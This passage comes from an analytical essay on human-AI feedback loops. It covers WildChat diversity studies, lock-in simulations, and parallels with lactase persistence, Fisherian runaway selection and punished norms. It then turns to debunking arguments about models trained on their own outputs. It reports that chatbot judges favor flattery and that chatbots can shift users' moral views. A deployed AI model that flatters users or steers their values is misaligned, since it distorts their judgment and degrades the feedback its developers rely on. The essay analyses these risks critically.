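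The instructions probably contributed to this result. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the issue complex, and required an "unambiguous stance." In the published transcripts, the simulated people were always assigned above-normal trust in the authority. The discussion included no new evidence, and the same language model played everyone, so its leanings could influence every participant.

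Some groups also reversed their positions. On population decline, beliefs moved from the view that a shrinking workforce would harm innovation to the view that a well-managed decline would benefit future generations. A self-reinforcing loop would have strengthened the original view. The reversal looks more like the iterated learning that Griffiths and Kalish analyzed, in which a chain of learners drifts toward the learners' own prior. A run in which the authority couldn't see the group's beliefs would help separate the effect of the loop from the language model's own biases.

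The researchers discarded an earlier simulation because the lock-in it produced depended on how they trimmed the data. In that simulation, 100 simulated users asked a tutor questions and added what they learned to a shared list of statements, which the researchers cut back to 100 items after each round. In two of three runs, the list ended up covering a single topic, which was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. When the researchers stopped cutting the list, the lock-in disappeared, as they explain in an appendix.

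### Measuring the variety of ideas in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, the collection of conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used to fine-tune a model. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built the collection by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations. The version that Qiu and colleagues analyzed contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations whose opening words matched those of more than 75 others, because these probably came from automated programs.

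A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "pregnancy", and an algorithm arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree. The tree has specific concepts at the bottom, groups of related concepts above them, and a single group containing everything at the top. For most tests, the researchers used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

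To measure diversity, the researchers repeatedly picked two concepts from people's messages and found the smallest group in the tree that contains both. This group is small if the concepts are closely related, and it is the whole tree if they have nothing in common. They converted the average group size to a logarithmic scale from 0, where all the concepts are identical, to 1, where they are all unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that a typical pair shares a group of about a thousand concepts.

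This score is very sensitive to repetition. If 99 percent of pairs in that tree were unrelated and 1 percent were identical, the score would be only 0.33, because the formula gives each identical pair a million times the weight of an unrelated one. A few people who return to the same subject many times could therefore lower the score substantially.

The score also measures which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. A hundred people arguing about abortion from every side would get a lower diversity score than a hundred who agree with one another about a hundred unrelated subjects. A war or an election could reduce the diversity of political topics without making anyone's opinions more alike. A fall in this score is therefore weak evidence of shared values, and it doesn't show whether people have stopped responding to contrary evidence.

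### Mixed results

The researchers first asked whether diversity declined over time. Diversity among value-laden concepts fell significantly in conversations with GPT-4 but rose significantly in those with GPT-3.5. Diversity across all concepts fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but they doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden topics.

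They then checked whether the trend changed abruptly on the days when the site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For example, diversity might have fallen by 1 percent a month before a switch and 3 percent a month after it. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change in the trend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it.

The main measure bent significantly downward at all three switches that had enough data. The results were fairly consistent across measures for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the January 2024 version of GPT-4. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, only two of the six measures bent significantly downward, and one bent upward, though not significantly.

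In a third analysis, the researchers followed individual users from the most active 1 percent. They estimated how each version update affected the diversity of a person's concepts, after adjusting for the date, language, conversation length and other factors. All six measures showed less diversity after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.030. On the main measure, the p-value was 0.07. The regressions covered a small sample of a very large dataset, between 181 and 272 users depending on the measure.

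Qiu and colleagues describe their findings as early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They make stronger claims elsewhere. In the introduction, they call the WildChat result the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs, a claim the mixed results don't justify.

Qiu and colleagues also seem to have formed their hypothesis after looking at similar data. In the abstract of a workshop version, they write that observations of declining diversity in ChatGPT use prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, the same data can't independently test the hypothesis. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on another set of chat logs, although two groups have since studied how WildChat's users behave.

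### Whether the new versions had learned from users

A bend in the trend could show that a new version changed what people discussed. To show a closed loop, the researchers would also need evidence that the version had this effect because of what it learned from people. A new version can differ in other ways, such as how often it refuses requests or how well it writes code, and any of these could change what people ask about.

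The new versions probably didn't learn from WildChat's own users. The site reached ChatGPT through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use the company's models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company doesn't train on API data by default. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI introduced this policy in March 2023, and WildChat's conversations begin a month later.

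Qiu and colleagues accept that OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations. They argue that this doesn't matter if WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. OpenAI does train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless people opt out. If it trained on those but not on WildChat's, the new versions would have learned from one group of people and influenced another, so the result depends on how similar the two groups are.

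Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models* lists December 2023 as the end of the training data for the January 2024 version of GPT-4, and April 2023 for the version before it. The newer version could therefore have learned from eight more months of text that ChatGPT had influenced.

However, OpenAI's documentation at the time listed September 2021 as the end of the training data for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Web text influenced by ChatGPT therefore can't explain the bend at that switch, which was among the clearest bends. OpenAI may have used more recent conversations when it fine-tuned that version, but the WildChat analysis contains no evidence of this.

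### Changes in who used the site

The diversity of a site's conversations can change even if none of its users do. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot during six months of 2024. Copilot's users as a group came to write more complex messages and ask for more demanding work, but individual users changed only about a third as much. The difference arose mainly because people who joined later used the chatbot differently from the start.

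Hicke and Tomlinson also examined a larger version of WildChat. Between March 2023 and August 2024, requests to generate text grew from 23 to 55 percent of conversations, while simple factual questions fell from 32 to 17 percent. This shift in use could easily change the variety of concepts in users' messages. Less active users took up more kinds of tasks over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a general narrowing.

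These findings also cast doubt on whether WildChat's users represent ChatGPT's. Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains an unusually large share of highly proficient users. Even the least active WildChat users did a lot of programming and creative writing. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot, so their results don't directly show how WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's.

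A gradual change in the user population can't easily explain a sudden bend in the trend, but a new version might attract different people within days or lead existing users to try different tasks. WildChat also let people choose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If people with certain interests moved from one model to the other, diversity could fall in one group of conversations and rise in the other without anyone's ideas changing.

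The per-user regressions address this problem by comparing each person with themselves, but WildChat identifies people only by scrambled internet addresses. Several people in one household or office can appear as a single user, and one person who changes networks can appear as several.

Habit is another possible explanation for narrowing within individuals. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied how 7,955 WildChat users worded their requests. Most settled into a few patterns within a handful of conversations and kept using them for very different tasks. When people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again. This shows that a new model can also increase variety, though the study looked at phrasing rather than ideas, and at a change between models rather than an update to one.

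### What a randomized study would need

Experiments have shown that conversations with a model can change people's judgments. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomized studies on their own chatbots to find out whether the rest of the loop operates. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. This would test the chatbot's influence on people, but not what later versions learn from them.

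A company could start by giving a random half of its users a new version and keeping the rest on the old one for several months. Any difference in what the two groups came to believe would be an effect of the update. But the company wouldn't know whether training on people's conversations had caused the difference, since the versions would also differ in other ways.

To isolate that cause, the company would need to train two new versions that differed only in their training data. One would learn from people who had used the previous version, and the other from similar people who had been randomly assigned not to use it. The company would then randomly divide new users between the two versions. Researchers would survey these users' opinions separately, so the results would not depend on which subjects came up in conversation.

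A single round could show that an influence had passed from one version's users to the next's. To learn whether the influence grows, the company would have to repeat the process, training each new version on data from users of the previous one. Testing for lock-in would also require showing people good evidence against their shared belief and checking whether they changed their minds.

Such a study would have to be large. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. A simple two-group experiment would need about 13,600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

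## Gene-culture coevolution and runaway sexual selection

No AI company appears to have published such a study, so knowledge of the AI loop's long-run behavior comes from theory and small experiments. Biologists have studied comparable loops for about a century, including some that ran for thousands of years. The need to survive limited one of the best-known loops, but theory suggests that others could lead a species to evolve toward almost any outcome.

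### Milk drinking and the ability to digest milk

In gene-culture coevolution, a custom changes which genes help people survive, and those genes may in turn affect the custom. The standard example is milk drinking. Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, but most people largely stop producing it in childhood. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, about a third of people today can drink milk throughout life without discomfort because they keep producing lactase, a trait called lactase persistence.

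In Europe the trait comes mainly from one changed letter of DNA near the lactase gene, and a copy from either parent is enough. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* lists four other changes in the same region that are associated with the trait in Arab and African populations. Several peoples therefore seem to have acquired the trait separately, which would be unlikely unless dairying favored it. The European variant also spread quickly. In *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) infer from the surrounding DNA that the variant is recent and that selection strongly favored it. The variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe.

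The usual explanation was a self-reinforcing loop. People who could digest milk were better nourished and left more children, their descendants relied more on milk, and this reliance favored the variant still more. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation against DNA from nearly 1,800 prehistoric people and 6,899 samples of animal fat that had soaked into pottery at 554 sites between 7000 BC and AD 1500. Carbon isotopes in the fat show whether it came from milk.

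The two records don't match the usual explanation. Milk use was widespread in Europe from the beginning of farming, when almost nobody had the variant. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant wasn't reasonably common until about 2000 BC. Regional differences in milk use also explained the variant's spread no better than assuming that selection was equally strong everywhere and at all times.

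Evershed and colleagues then studied about 333,000 living British volunteers. Of those without the variant, 92 percent mainly used fresh cow's milk, compared with 93 percent of those with it. The variant made no meaningful difference to how long people lived or how many children they had. Milk evidently does little harm to healthy adults who lack the variant.

Diarrhea could have been far more dangerous in prehistory, because it can kill someone who is starving or already ill. To test this, the researchers used swings in population size as a sign of famine and the density of settlements as a sign of exposure to disease. Compared with constant selection, the genetic data were 689 times as probable if selection followed the population swings and 284 times as probable if it followed settlement density.

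These ratios are large, but they compare each explanation only with the weak alternative of constant selection. Both measures are also indirect. Sunlight explained the data better than constant selection too, perhaps only because it varies with latitude. Pottery fats show which pots held milk, but they don't show how much milk people drank or whether they had fermented it, which removes much of the sugar. The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for famine and disease in particular.

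Dairying changed which genes were favored, since the variant would have been of little use without milk. But there is little sign that the variant made people use more milk, so in the most famous example of a gene-culture loop, the influence may have run mostly from culture to genes. Customs can also spread without a genetic response. Evershed and colleagues note that milk consumption in China has grown more than 25-fold in five decades, although few people there have the trait. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, mentions the Mongolian steppe, where dairying is widespread but lactose tolerance has never been common.

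### Fisher's idea and Lande's equations

A peacock's tail makes it easier for predators to catch him, so survival alone can't explain it. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and biologist, proposed an explanation in 1915 and developed it in 1930. Suppose some females prefer males with slightly longer tails. Their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so the genes for both end up in the same families. Choosing long-tailed males therefore also spreads the preference. Fisher thought such a preference might begin because longer tails were a sign of health, then grow strong enough to outweigh the harm to survival.

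Russell Lande turned this into a mathematical model in 1981. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, credit it with the first confirmation that a runaway was possible. In each generation,

change in average ornament = ½ × G × β

change in average preference = ½ × B × β

G is the genetic variance of the ornament, which measures how much males' ornaments differ for inherited reasons. B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, which measures how strongly the genes for the two are associated. β is the net force of selection on the ornament. The ½ is there because only males have the ornament.

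In Lande's model, the preference changes only because its genes tend to be inherited with those for the ornament. Selection does not act on the preference directly, because every female mates and has the same number of offspring whatever she prefers, and males contribute nothing but sperm.

The force β depends on both mates and survival. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, give a formula for several kinds of preference. In the simplest kind, females always like a bigger ornament more, and the formula becomes

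β = y − α × (z − θ)

where y is the average preference, z is the average ornament, θ is the ornament size that is best for survival, and α is the strength of natural selection against other sizes. Evolution stops when β is zero, which happens whenever y = α × (z − θ). This is the equation of a line, not a single point. A weak preference can balance a slightly long tail, and a strong preference can balance a very long one. Nothing in the equations favors one point on this line over another, so a population's final state depends on where it started and on chance.

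Whether a population moves toward the line or away from it depends on a simple comparison. Each unit of growth in the ornament brings B/G units of growth in the preference and α units of extra resistance from natural selection. If

B / G > α

the preference grows faster than the resistance, and the ornament and preference run away together. For some other kinds of preference, B/G has to exceed a larger number.

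Suppose G is 1, α is 0.2, and tails start at the best length for survival. Females start with a preference of 0.1, which makes them about 10 percent more likely to choose a male whose tail is one centimeter longer. If B is 0.1, the average tail settles one centimeter above the best length for survival. If B is 0.3, the excess is 0.6 centimeters after 10 generations, 10 after 50 and 131 after 100. If females had begun with an equal preference for shorter tails, tails would have shrunk at the same rate.

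Real tails can't grow like that, and the result depends on how females choose. In simulations from *Evolution of female multiple mating*, a display and a preference with no fitness penalty kept rising until they reached a limit built into the program. In *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, no simulation of one type of preference met Lande's condition for a runaway. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway sexual selection when female preferences are directly selected*, found that "bigger is always better" preferences are especially prone to runaways. If each female has a favorite size, a runaway requires very large differences between females. Mead and Arnold suspect that stable outcomes are the most common in nature, because they require less extreme genetic values.

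### Adding a cost to choosing

Choosing a mate usually costs something. A choosy female spends longer searching, which exposes her to predators, and she may fail to mate at all. The equations then need a second force, γ, which acts on the preference itself:

change in average ornament = ½ × (G × β + B × γ)

change in average preference = ½ × (B × β + H × γ)

γ = −k × y

H is the genetic variance of the preference and k is the strength of the cost. Unless the genes for ornament and preference are perfectly correlated, both changes are zero only if β and γ are both zero. γ is zero only when females have no preference, and β is then zero only when the ornament is at its best size for survival, so the line of equilibria shrinks to a single point.

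On the original line, choosy and indifferent females had equally many offspring, so selection neither raised nor lowered the preference. If being choosy even slightly reduces a female's number of offspring, indifferent females have an advantage, so the average preference declines and tails shorten with it. In the stable example above, with an H of 0.2 and a k of 0.05, the excess tail length eventually halves about every 65 generations. If some choosiness instead increases females' number of offspring, for instance by helping them avoid diseased mates, the single outcome includes a preference and perhaps a longer tail.

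Natural selection removes the line of possible outcomes only if it penalizes females for the choice itself. Lande and Arnold considered species in which females also grow a version of the male ornament, and natural selection acts on the female version too. This selection slowed a runaway but left the line in place, because it did not penalize any female for her preferences.

Interest in Lande's model declined when costs seemed to rule out runaways, but Mead and Arnold describe later models in which runaways occur despite costs. In the equations above, a cost leaves only one possible resting point, but that point is unstable if B is greater than about α × G + k × H, so a weak cost doesn't guarantee that the population will reach it. In the runaway example, with an H of 0.2, k would have to exceed about 0.5 to make that point stable, which is ten times the cost that was enough to undo the ornament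 in the stable example.

In some of the later models, ornament and preference never settle but grow and decline in endless cycles. As of 2004, Mead and Arnold knew of no measurements of how strongly selection acts on preferences in any species, so they could not say which of these outcomes was typical.

### Norms maintained by punishment

A group can also keep a custom in place by punishing anyone who abandons it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined this in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). Suppose each person loses c by following a norm, and the rest of the group imposes a penalty p on anyone who breaks it. A lone rule-breaker avoids losing c but loses p, so the norm is stable if p is greater than c. The norm's effect on the group doesn't change this comparison, because one person's defection hardly alters that effect. Punishment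 can therefore maintain a ruinous custom as easily as food sharing. The main difficulty is that punishing takes effort, so people who follow the norm but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who punish (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Boyd and Richerson's solution is that the group also punishes people who fail to punish.

Competition between groups may provide an outside check on a group's norms, since a group with a ruinous norm may shrink, lose a war or copy a more successful neighbor. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, dispute that such competition is needed to explain why people cooperate. Even if they are right, something still has to remove the harmful norms that punishment can maintain. Competition does this only while several groups have different norms, and it favors norms that help a group win, which may include cruelty to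 outsiders.

### How the AI loop compares

| | Milk digestion | Sexual selection | Punished norms | AI loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is inherited | A gene variant, alongside the custom of dairying | Genes for ornament and preference | Rules and the habit of enforcing them | Training text, ratings and written principles |
| What selects | Survival, probably in famine and disease | Mates and survival | Other members of the group | Raters, users, developers and model judges |
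| Speed | Thousands of years | Many generations | As fast as people learn and enforce rules | Months between versions |
| Separate populations | Many | Many | Many, if groups stay distinct | A few developers with overlapping data |
| Outside cost | Illness and death | Predators and time spent choosing | Losing to other groups | Failed tasks and lost users, but little on questions of value |

Mistakes are easier to reverse in the AI loop than in biological evolution, provided someone notices them. A developer can keep old models and text, remove a batch of ratings or retrain from an earlier point, while a species can't deliberately return to an earlier set of genes. However, the origin of a model's values is harder to trace, because the model may learn from many earlier models at once, including those of rival companies.

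Fisher's runaway depends on the same offspring inheriting both the ornament and the taste for it. Human raters don't pass their tastes to a model in this way. A model that both writes and judges answers comes closer, because training it to write in a certain style may also teach it to prefer that style in others. The covariance B then corresponds to the link between what the model writes and what it favors as a judge, which can be weak when the judge follows written principles.

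The loop between models and people can move much faster than gene-culture coevolution. Evershed and colleagues estimate that selection favored the European milk variant by 1.1 to 1.7 percent per generation of 28 years, averaged over the whole area they studied. At 1.4 percent, a variant would need about 330 generations, or 9,000 years, to rise from 1 percent of gene copies to half. By contrast, the year or so of ChatGPT conversations that Qiu and colleagues analyzed included at least three switches to a new version. People who take decades to learn from the consequences of a moral view may be too slow to correct a loop this fast. But developers can also act quickly, as OpenAI apparently did with "delve".

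Biologists can tell that dairying favored lactase persistence partly because the trait evolved several times in different places. Comparing AI companies in the same way would be less informative, because their models learn from much of the same web and from one another's output. Models from rival companies already agree with one another more than human readers do about which sentences matter. If all the models share a mistaken value, there may be no unaffected model to compare them with.

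A paid rater who prefers a pleasing but bad answer usually loses nothing by choosing it, much like the females in Lande's original model. A programmer who relies on faulty code soon finds out, and may switch to another model. This deterrent is much weaker for moral advice, where the harm may appear years later or fall on someone else. Commercial pressure also favors whatever keeps customers, just as famine favored whatever kept people alive. Neither necessarily favors true moral beliefs, which is the point of the debunking argument.

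### Which parts of the comparison are mathematical

Lande's equations exactly match those of Wei and colleagues for models and users in some respects. In the simplest kind of mating preference, a male's chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to the product of preference and ornament. Wei and colleagues use the same formula for people choosing among many outputs, with an output's features in place of the ornament. In both cases, one round of mild selection changes the average by about the variance times the strength of the preference. In the earlier example with answers A and B, A began at 50 percent, so the variance was 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. People preferred A by 0.1, and 0.25 × 0.1 is 0.025, which matches A's rise to 52.5 percent in the first round.

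Lande assumes that mutation constantly replaces the variation that selection removes, so a runaway has no end in the equations. When there is no reference data, the model by Wei and colleagues has no source of new variation, and the runaway stops once a single answer remains.

The two models also differ in how preferences change, which matters more for the AI loop. In Lande's model, when choosiness doesn't reduce females' fitness, the preference changes only while the ornament does. Under Wei and colleagues' drift rule, preferences keep moving until they match the outputs, so reference data that hold the outputs in place also determine the preferences.

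If people's preferences instead changed only when the outputs did, reference data would not have this effect. Each starting preference could settle at its own balance with the data, giving a range of outcomes like Lande's line. Natural selection on tails also pulls toward a fixed standard, and it leaves Lande's line intact because it does not act on preferences. Whether a fixed body of human writing can undo a shift in people's values therefore depends partly on which rule describes people better. No experiment has compared the two rules.

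The closest biological counterpart to Wei and colleagues' users may be animals whose preferences respond to the mates they encounter. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* shows that runaway selection can then occur even if no genes link ornament and preference. This removes the most obvious objection to the comparison, which is that users and models have no such genetic link.

Both models of the basic loop also hold the strength of preferences fixed. Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023) let it evolve in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*. Preferences generally did not become ever stronger when each female had a favorite ornament size and natural selection favored an intermediate size, but they could when natural selection always favored smaller ornaments. Nobody has done the same analysis for people who become more or less selective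 as they use a model.

Other parts of the comparison are only verbal. *Runaway evolution from male-male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) identifies an evolving source of selection as the common feature of runaways driven by mate choice and by fights between males. The AI loop has this feature, but so would a loop in which every bias faded instead of growing. The rise and fall of "delve" resembles the cycles in some models of mate choice, but those models don't include people or developers deliberately turning against a word. No one has derived an equation linking famine or punishment to the training of language models.

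The cost of choosing may have a mathematical counterpart. Some people in the persuasion experiments later returned to roughly their earlier views. If they returned for reasons they have apart from the model, the return acts directly on their preferences, as k does in the equations for costly choice. It would then favor a single outcome, set by those reasons. Like a weak cost of choosing, a weak tendency to return might not prevent a runaway.

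## Whether circular training undermines an AI's values

A model's values could come from a closed loop and still be good. Showing that the loop undermines them requires a further argument, most of which can be drawn from Street's and Joyce's debunking arguments about human morality.

### The argument and its premises

Call a value sound if it is correct by whichever standard applies. The standard might be a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, or the judgment that people would reach carefully and without a model's help. The strongest case against circular training then has six premises:

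1. Raters, model judges and training text favored certain values, and the model has those values for that reason.
2. Earlier models had already shaped the raters, judges and text.
3. Training would therefore have produced the same values whether or not they were sound.
4. If so, neither the model's values nor the raters' agreement with them is a reason to think the values sound.
5. Nobody has an independent way to check the values.
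6. People should not trust values that they have no independent reason to think sound.

It follows that people should not trust the model's values.

Hardly anyone would dispute that training explains a model's values, but the explanation may still be reassuring. Street thinks an argument like the Darwinian one can start from any cause of people's value judgments that meets two conditions. The cause must have shaped the judgments so much that most of them would be doubtful if its influence were a distortion. There must also be a better scientific explanation of the judgments than that people grasped moral truths.

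Training easily has enough influence. The condition about explanation is harder to apply, because training, unlike natural selection, works partly through raters' moral judgments.

Evolution therefore casts doubt on whether human judgment tracks moral truth. A closed loop raises a separate doubt about whether models track human judgment. A model could match human judgment even if that judgment didn't track moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that it is less implausible than most people assume that human judgment does track moral truth. Even without a loop, models track human judgment imperfectly. *Against Coercion* points out that raters are usually not experts in ethics and may reward an answer for sounding confident or looking tidy.

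It is only partly true that earlier models shaped the raters and text that later models learn from. Workers on Prolific seem to rarely copy AI output in secret, and people still write most of the web, but Anthropic deliberately trains later Claude models on data that Claude produced.

A model's values can still depend on what people think even when earlier models heavily influence them. Suppose each model takes 90 percent of its view on a question from its predecessor and 10 percent from unaided people. If the first model's view is 20 percentage points away from theirs, the gap shrinks to 7 points after ten rounds and about 2 after twenty. Had those people held a different view, the models would have slowly moved toward that one instead. Training would produce the same values regardless of what people thought only if the independent share were zero, or if the loop amplified leanings faster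 than independent input corrected them. The second can happen in Wei and colleagues' equations when there is too little reference data.

### What copying does to agreement

The premise about agreement is correct, and simple arithmetic shows how much copying can cost. Suppose a question has a right answer, A or B, and ten raters who work alone each have a 70 percent chance of finding it. Each rater is then 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to choose A if A is right as if A is wrong. If all ten choose A, these factors multiply:

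(0.7 / 0.3)^10 ≈ 4,800

If ten raters, each right 70 percent of the time, independently choose A over B, someone who started with even odds should be 99.98 percent sure of A. If all ten instead copied one model that is also right 70 percent of the time, nine of their ratings add no evidence. The odds then rise only by a factor of 2.3, and the same person should be 70 percent sure. An eleventh, equally accurate rater who worked alone and also chose A would raise the factor to 5.4.

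If raters copy the model only some of the time, the result falls between these extremes.

| Chance that each rater copies the model | Factor by which ten matching answers multiply the odds | Confidence, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,800 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 4,700 | 99.98% |
| 30% | 190 | 99.5% |
| 60% | 17 | 95% |
| 100% | 2.3 | 70% |

Occasional copying does little harm to a large panel. But the figures hold only if raters who work alone make unrelated mistakes. Real raters have read the same news and gone to similar schools, so even when no model is involved, ten matching answers raise the odds that the answer is right by less than a factor of 4,800. People who overlook the copying altogether will count the same evidence twice and be far too confident. The same double counting causes the runaway confidence in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

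### Lost confirmation and lost support

To the extent that raters in a training loop depend on a model, their agreement no longer confirms its values, but those values keep the support they began with. Similarly, when a hundred newspapers reprint a reporter's eyewitness account of a fire, the reprints add no evidence, but the account is as trustworthy as it was before.

A model's values can lose their original support if the training loop changes them along the way. Suppose a model starts with a view that has a 70 percent chance of being right, and each round of training has a 2 percent chance of reversing the view. After 20 rounds, the current model's view has a 59 percent chance of being right, and with more rounds that chance keeps falling toward 50 percent. A loop that amplifies a mistaken tendency could do more damage faster. Before concluding from the existence of a loop that a model's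 values have lost their original support, one therefore has to measure how accurately the loop copies them.

The full argument instead reaches its stronger conclusion from the premise that people should not trust values they have no independent reason to think sound. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that this kind of principle rules out too many beliefs. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on them at some point, so the principle would rule out every belief about the physical world, including the belief that evolution happened. It would also rule out beliefs about how developers train models. Vavova accepts a weaker principle, that people should give up a belief when they have good reason to think it mistaken. Under that principle, the debunker has to produce evidence of error.

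Such evidence requires something to compare the belief with. Vavova gives an example from hiring of a debunking argument that works. In experiments, people preferred job candidates with stereotypically white names to candidates with stereotypically Black names and otherwise identical CVs. Someone who learns this and already believes that race is irrelevant to the job has reason to doubt their own rankings. A person who set aside every moral belief at once would have no such reason, because without any idea of what morality requires, they could not tell whether the beliefs that evolution favored differ from the true ones. Vavova concludes that a debunking argument generally gets weaker the more beliefs it targets.

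By this standard, the circularity argument is strongest against particular leanings. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial chatbots favor flattery far more than people do, which is a good reason to distrust a taste for flattery in any model that learned from such chatbots' judgments. No similar comparison could show that all of a model's values are wrong, because people would need some of those same values to make the comparison.

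Vavova's principle could also make a developer complacent. A company that never compares its model with independent judgments will find no evidence of error, so the principle would let it keep trusting the model, even though a lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone has looked for errors.

### Human moral teaching is circular too

Parents teach their children values they learned from their own parents, and few people think this alone discredits morality. Philosophers also reason in something like a circle when they use reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. If circularity were enough to undermine a model's values, it would undermine people's values too.

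This would not reassure Street, because on her Darwinian argument human reflection is itself only "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". Human teaching has also preserved harmful customs, including some norms that punishment can stabilize.

Outside influences may be what protects human morality from its own circularity. Children compare their parents with their friends' parents, read old books, move away, and suffer when a rule works badly. One household's mistake also reaches only a few people, whereas a model can pass the same mistake to the millions it talks with. Human teaching shows that circularity alone does not have to undermine values, but a closed loop between people and a few models may have fewer outside influences to correct it.

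*The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, also by Vavova, presents a dilemma for people who use evolution to debunk morality. Either evolution gives people no reason to worry about their moral beliefs, or it does and they can correct themselves. The same may be true of AI, but only while people still have a way to correct a model.

### Copying good values

A feedback loop that only copies values will preserve good ones as well as bad ones. Two philosophical defenses of human morality suggest why the original values might have been good.

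David Enoch's defense, as Vavova describes it, assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection led people to value survival, and so toward a moral truth, although nothing in the process detected that truth. A defender of approval training could similarly assume that people usually benefit from answers they approve of. Street objects that such a defense takes for granted the kind of judgment in doubt. The assumption about approval is easier to examine, because researchers can measure some of the benefits, and it sometimes fails. For example, the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' writing experiment were about as satisfied as unaided writers, despite finding their essays less creative.

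Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that some basic moral claims, such as that pain is bad, are true because of what moral concepts mean, so someone who denied them would no longer be talking about morality. If this is right, a model that still used moral words competently could not lose these values, however long the loop ran. But the argument covers only claims that almost nobody disputes. It doesn't settle how to weigh a moral rule against a good outcome, the kind of question on which Lyu and colleagues' chatbots changed people's minds.

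### When values depend on attitudes

Street avoids skepticism by adopting constructivism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own attitudes. A value judgment is true for someone if it would survive reflective equilibrium. People can still be wrong, because someone who treats outsiders badly may have other values that would rule this out on reflection. But on this view there is no further moral truth. Truth depends on the attitudes people have, in Street's words, "however we originally came to have them", so it does not matter that natural selection supplied the starting attitudes.

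That phrase has an odd consequence when the attitudes come from a model. Suppose a company's model tells people that adults owe their aging parents nothing, and it gradually persuades nearly everyone. If people's attitudes after the persuasion count, the model was wrong at first and the company made it right by changing the public's mind. If their earlier attitudes count, a model has an independent standard to track, which is what people would have concluded without it.

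A constructivist therefore has to say which attitudes count. In the example with drifting preferences, people who at first slightly preferred answer A could end up sincerely endorsing B, so the verdict can depend on whether their earlier or later attitudes count.

Reflection might solve the problem in some cases. Many people who learned that a chatbot had manipulated them would drop the view it gave them, because they also value making up their own minds. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, make a related point about evolution. If people would give up the belief that wasting food is always wrong once they knew how they came to hold it, then on a constructivist view its origin counts against it. Reflection works only for people who care where their values came from, and a feedback loop could weaken that concern too.

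Street's version of constructivism also makes reasons relative to each agent. If a language model counts as an agent with attitudes, its values might be correct for the model but wrong for the people it advises. Constructivism could then imply that the model's values are not mistaken without giving anyone a reason to take its advice.

### Persuasion by good argument

Some of the changes that models cause in people's values may be improvements. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes a belief's causes from the grounds for it. Someone may believe that Tom's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, if someone changes their mind about euthanasia because a chatbot mentioned something they had overlooked, they have gained a reason that is just as good as if it had come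 from a person.

Such cases are hard to tell from mere persuasion. One test is whether people would have changed their minds just as readily if the model had argued the opposite. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people a rule-based or an outcome-based chatbot, and the direction in which people's views shifted depended on which one they got. Both chatbots may have raised real considerations, and a person who heard from both might have judged better than before. But a widely used model that consistently leans one way presents mostly one side, so even good arguments could leave people with a lopsided view.

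If a model has convinced a rater of a view, the rater's agreement doesn't confirm it, however good the argument was. Other people can still examine the argument, so it helps if developers collect raters' reasons as well as their choices.

### Models that encounter the argument

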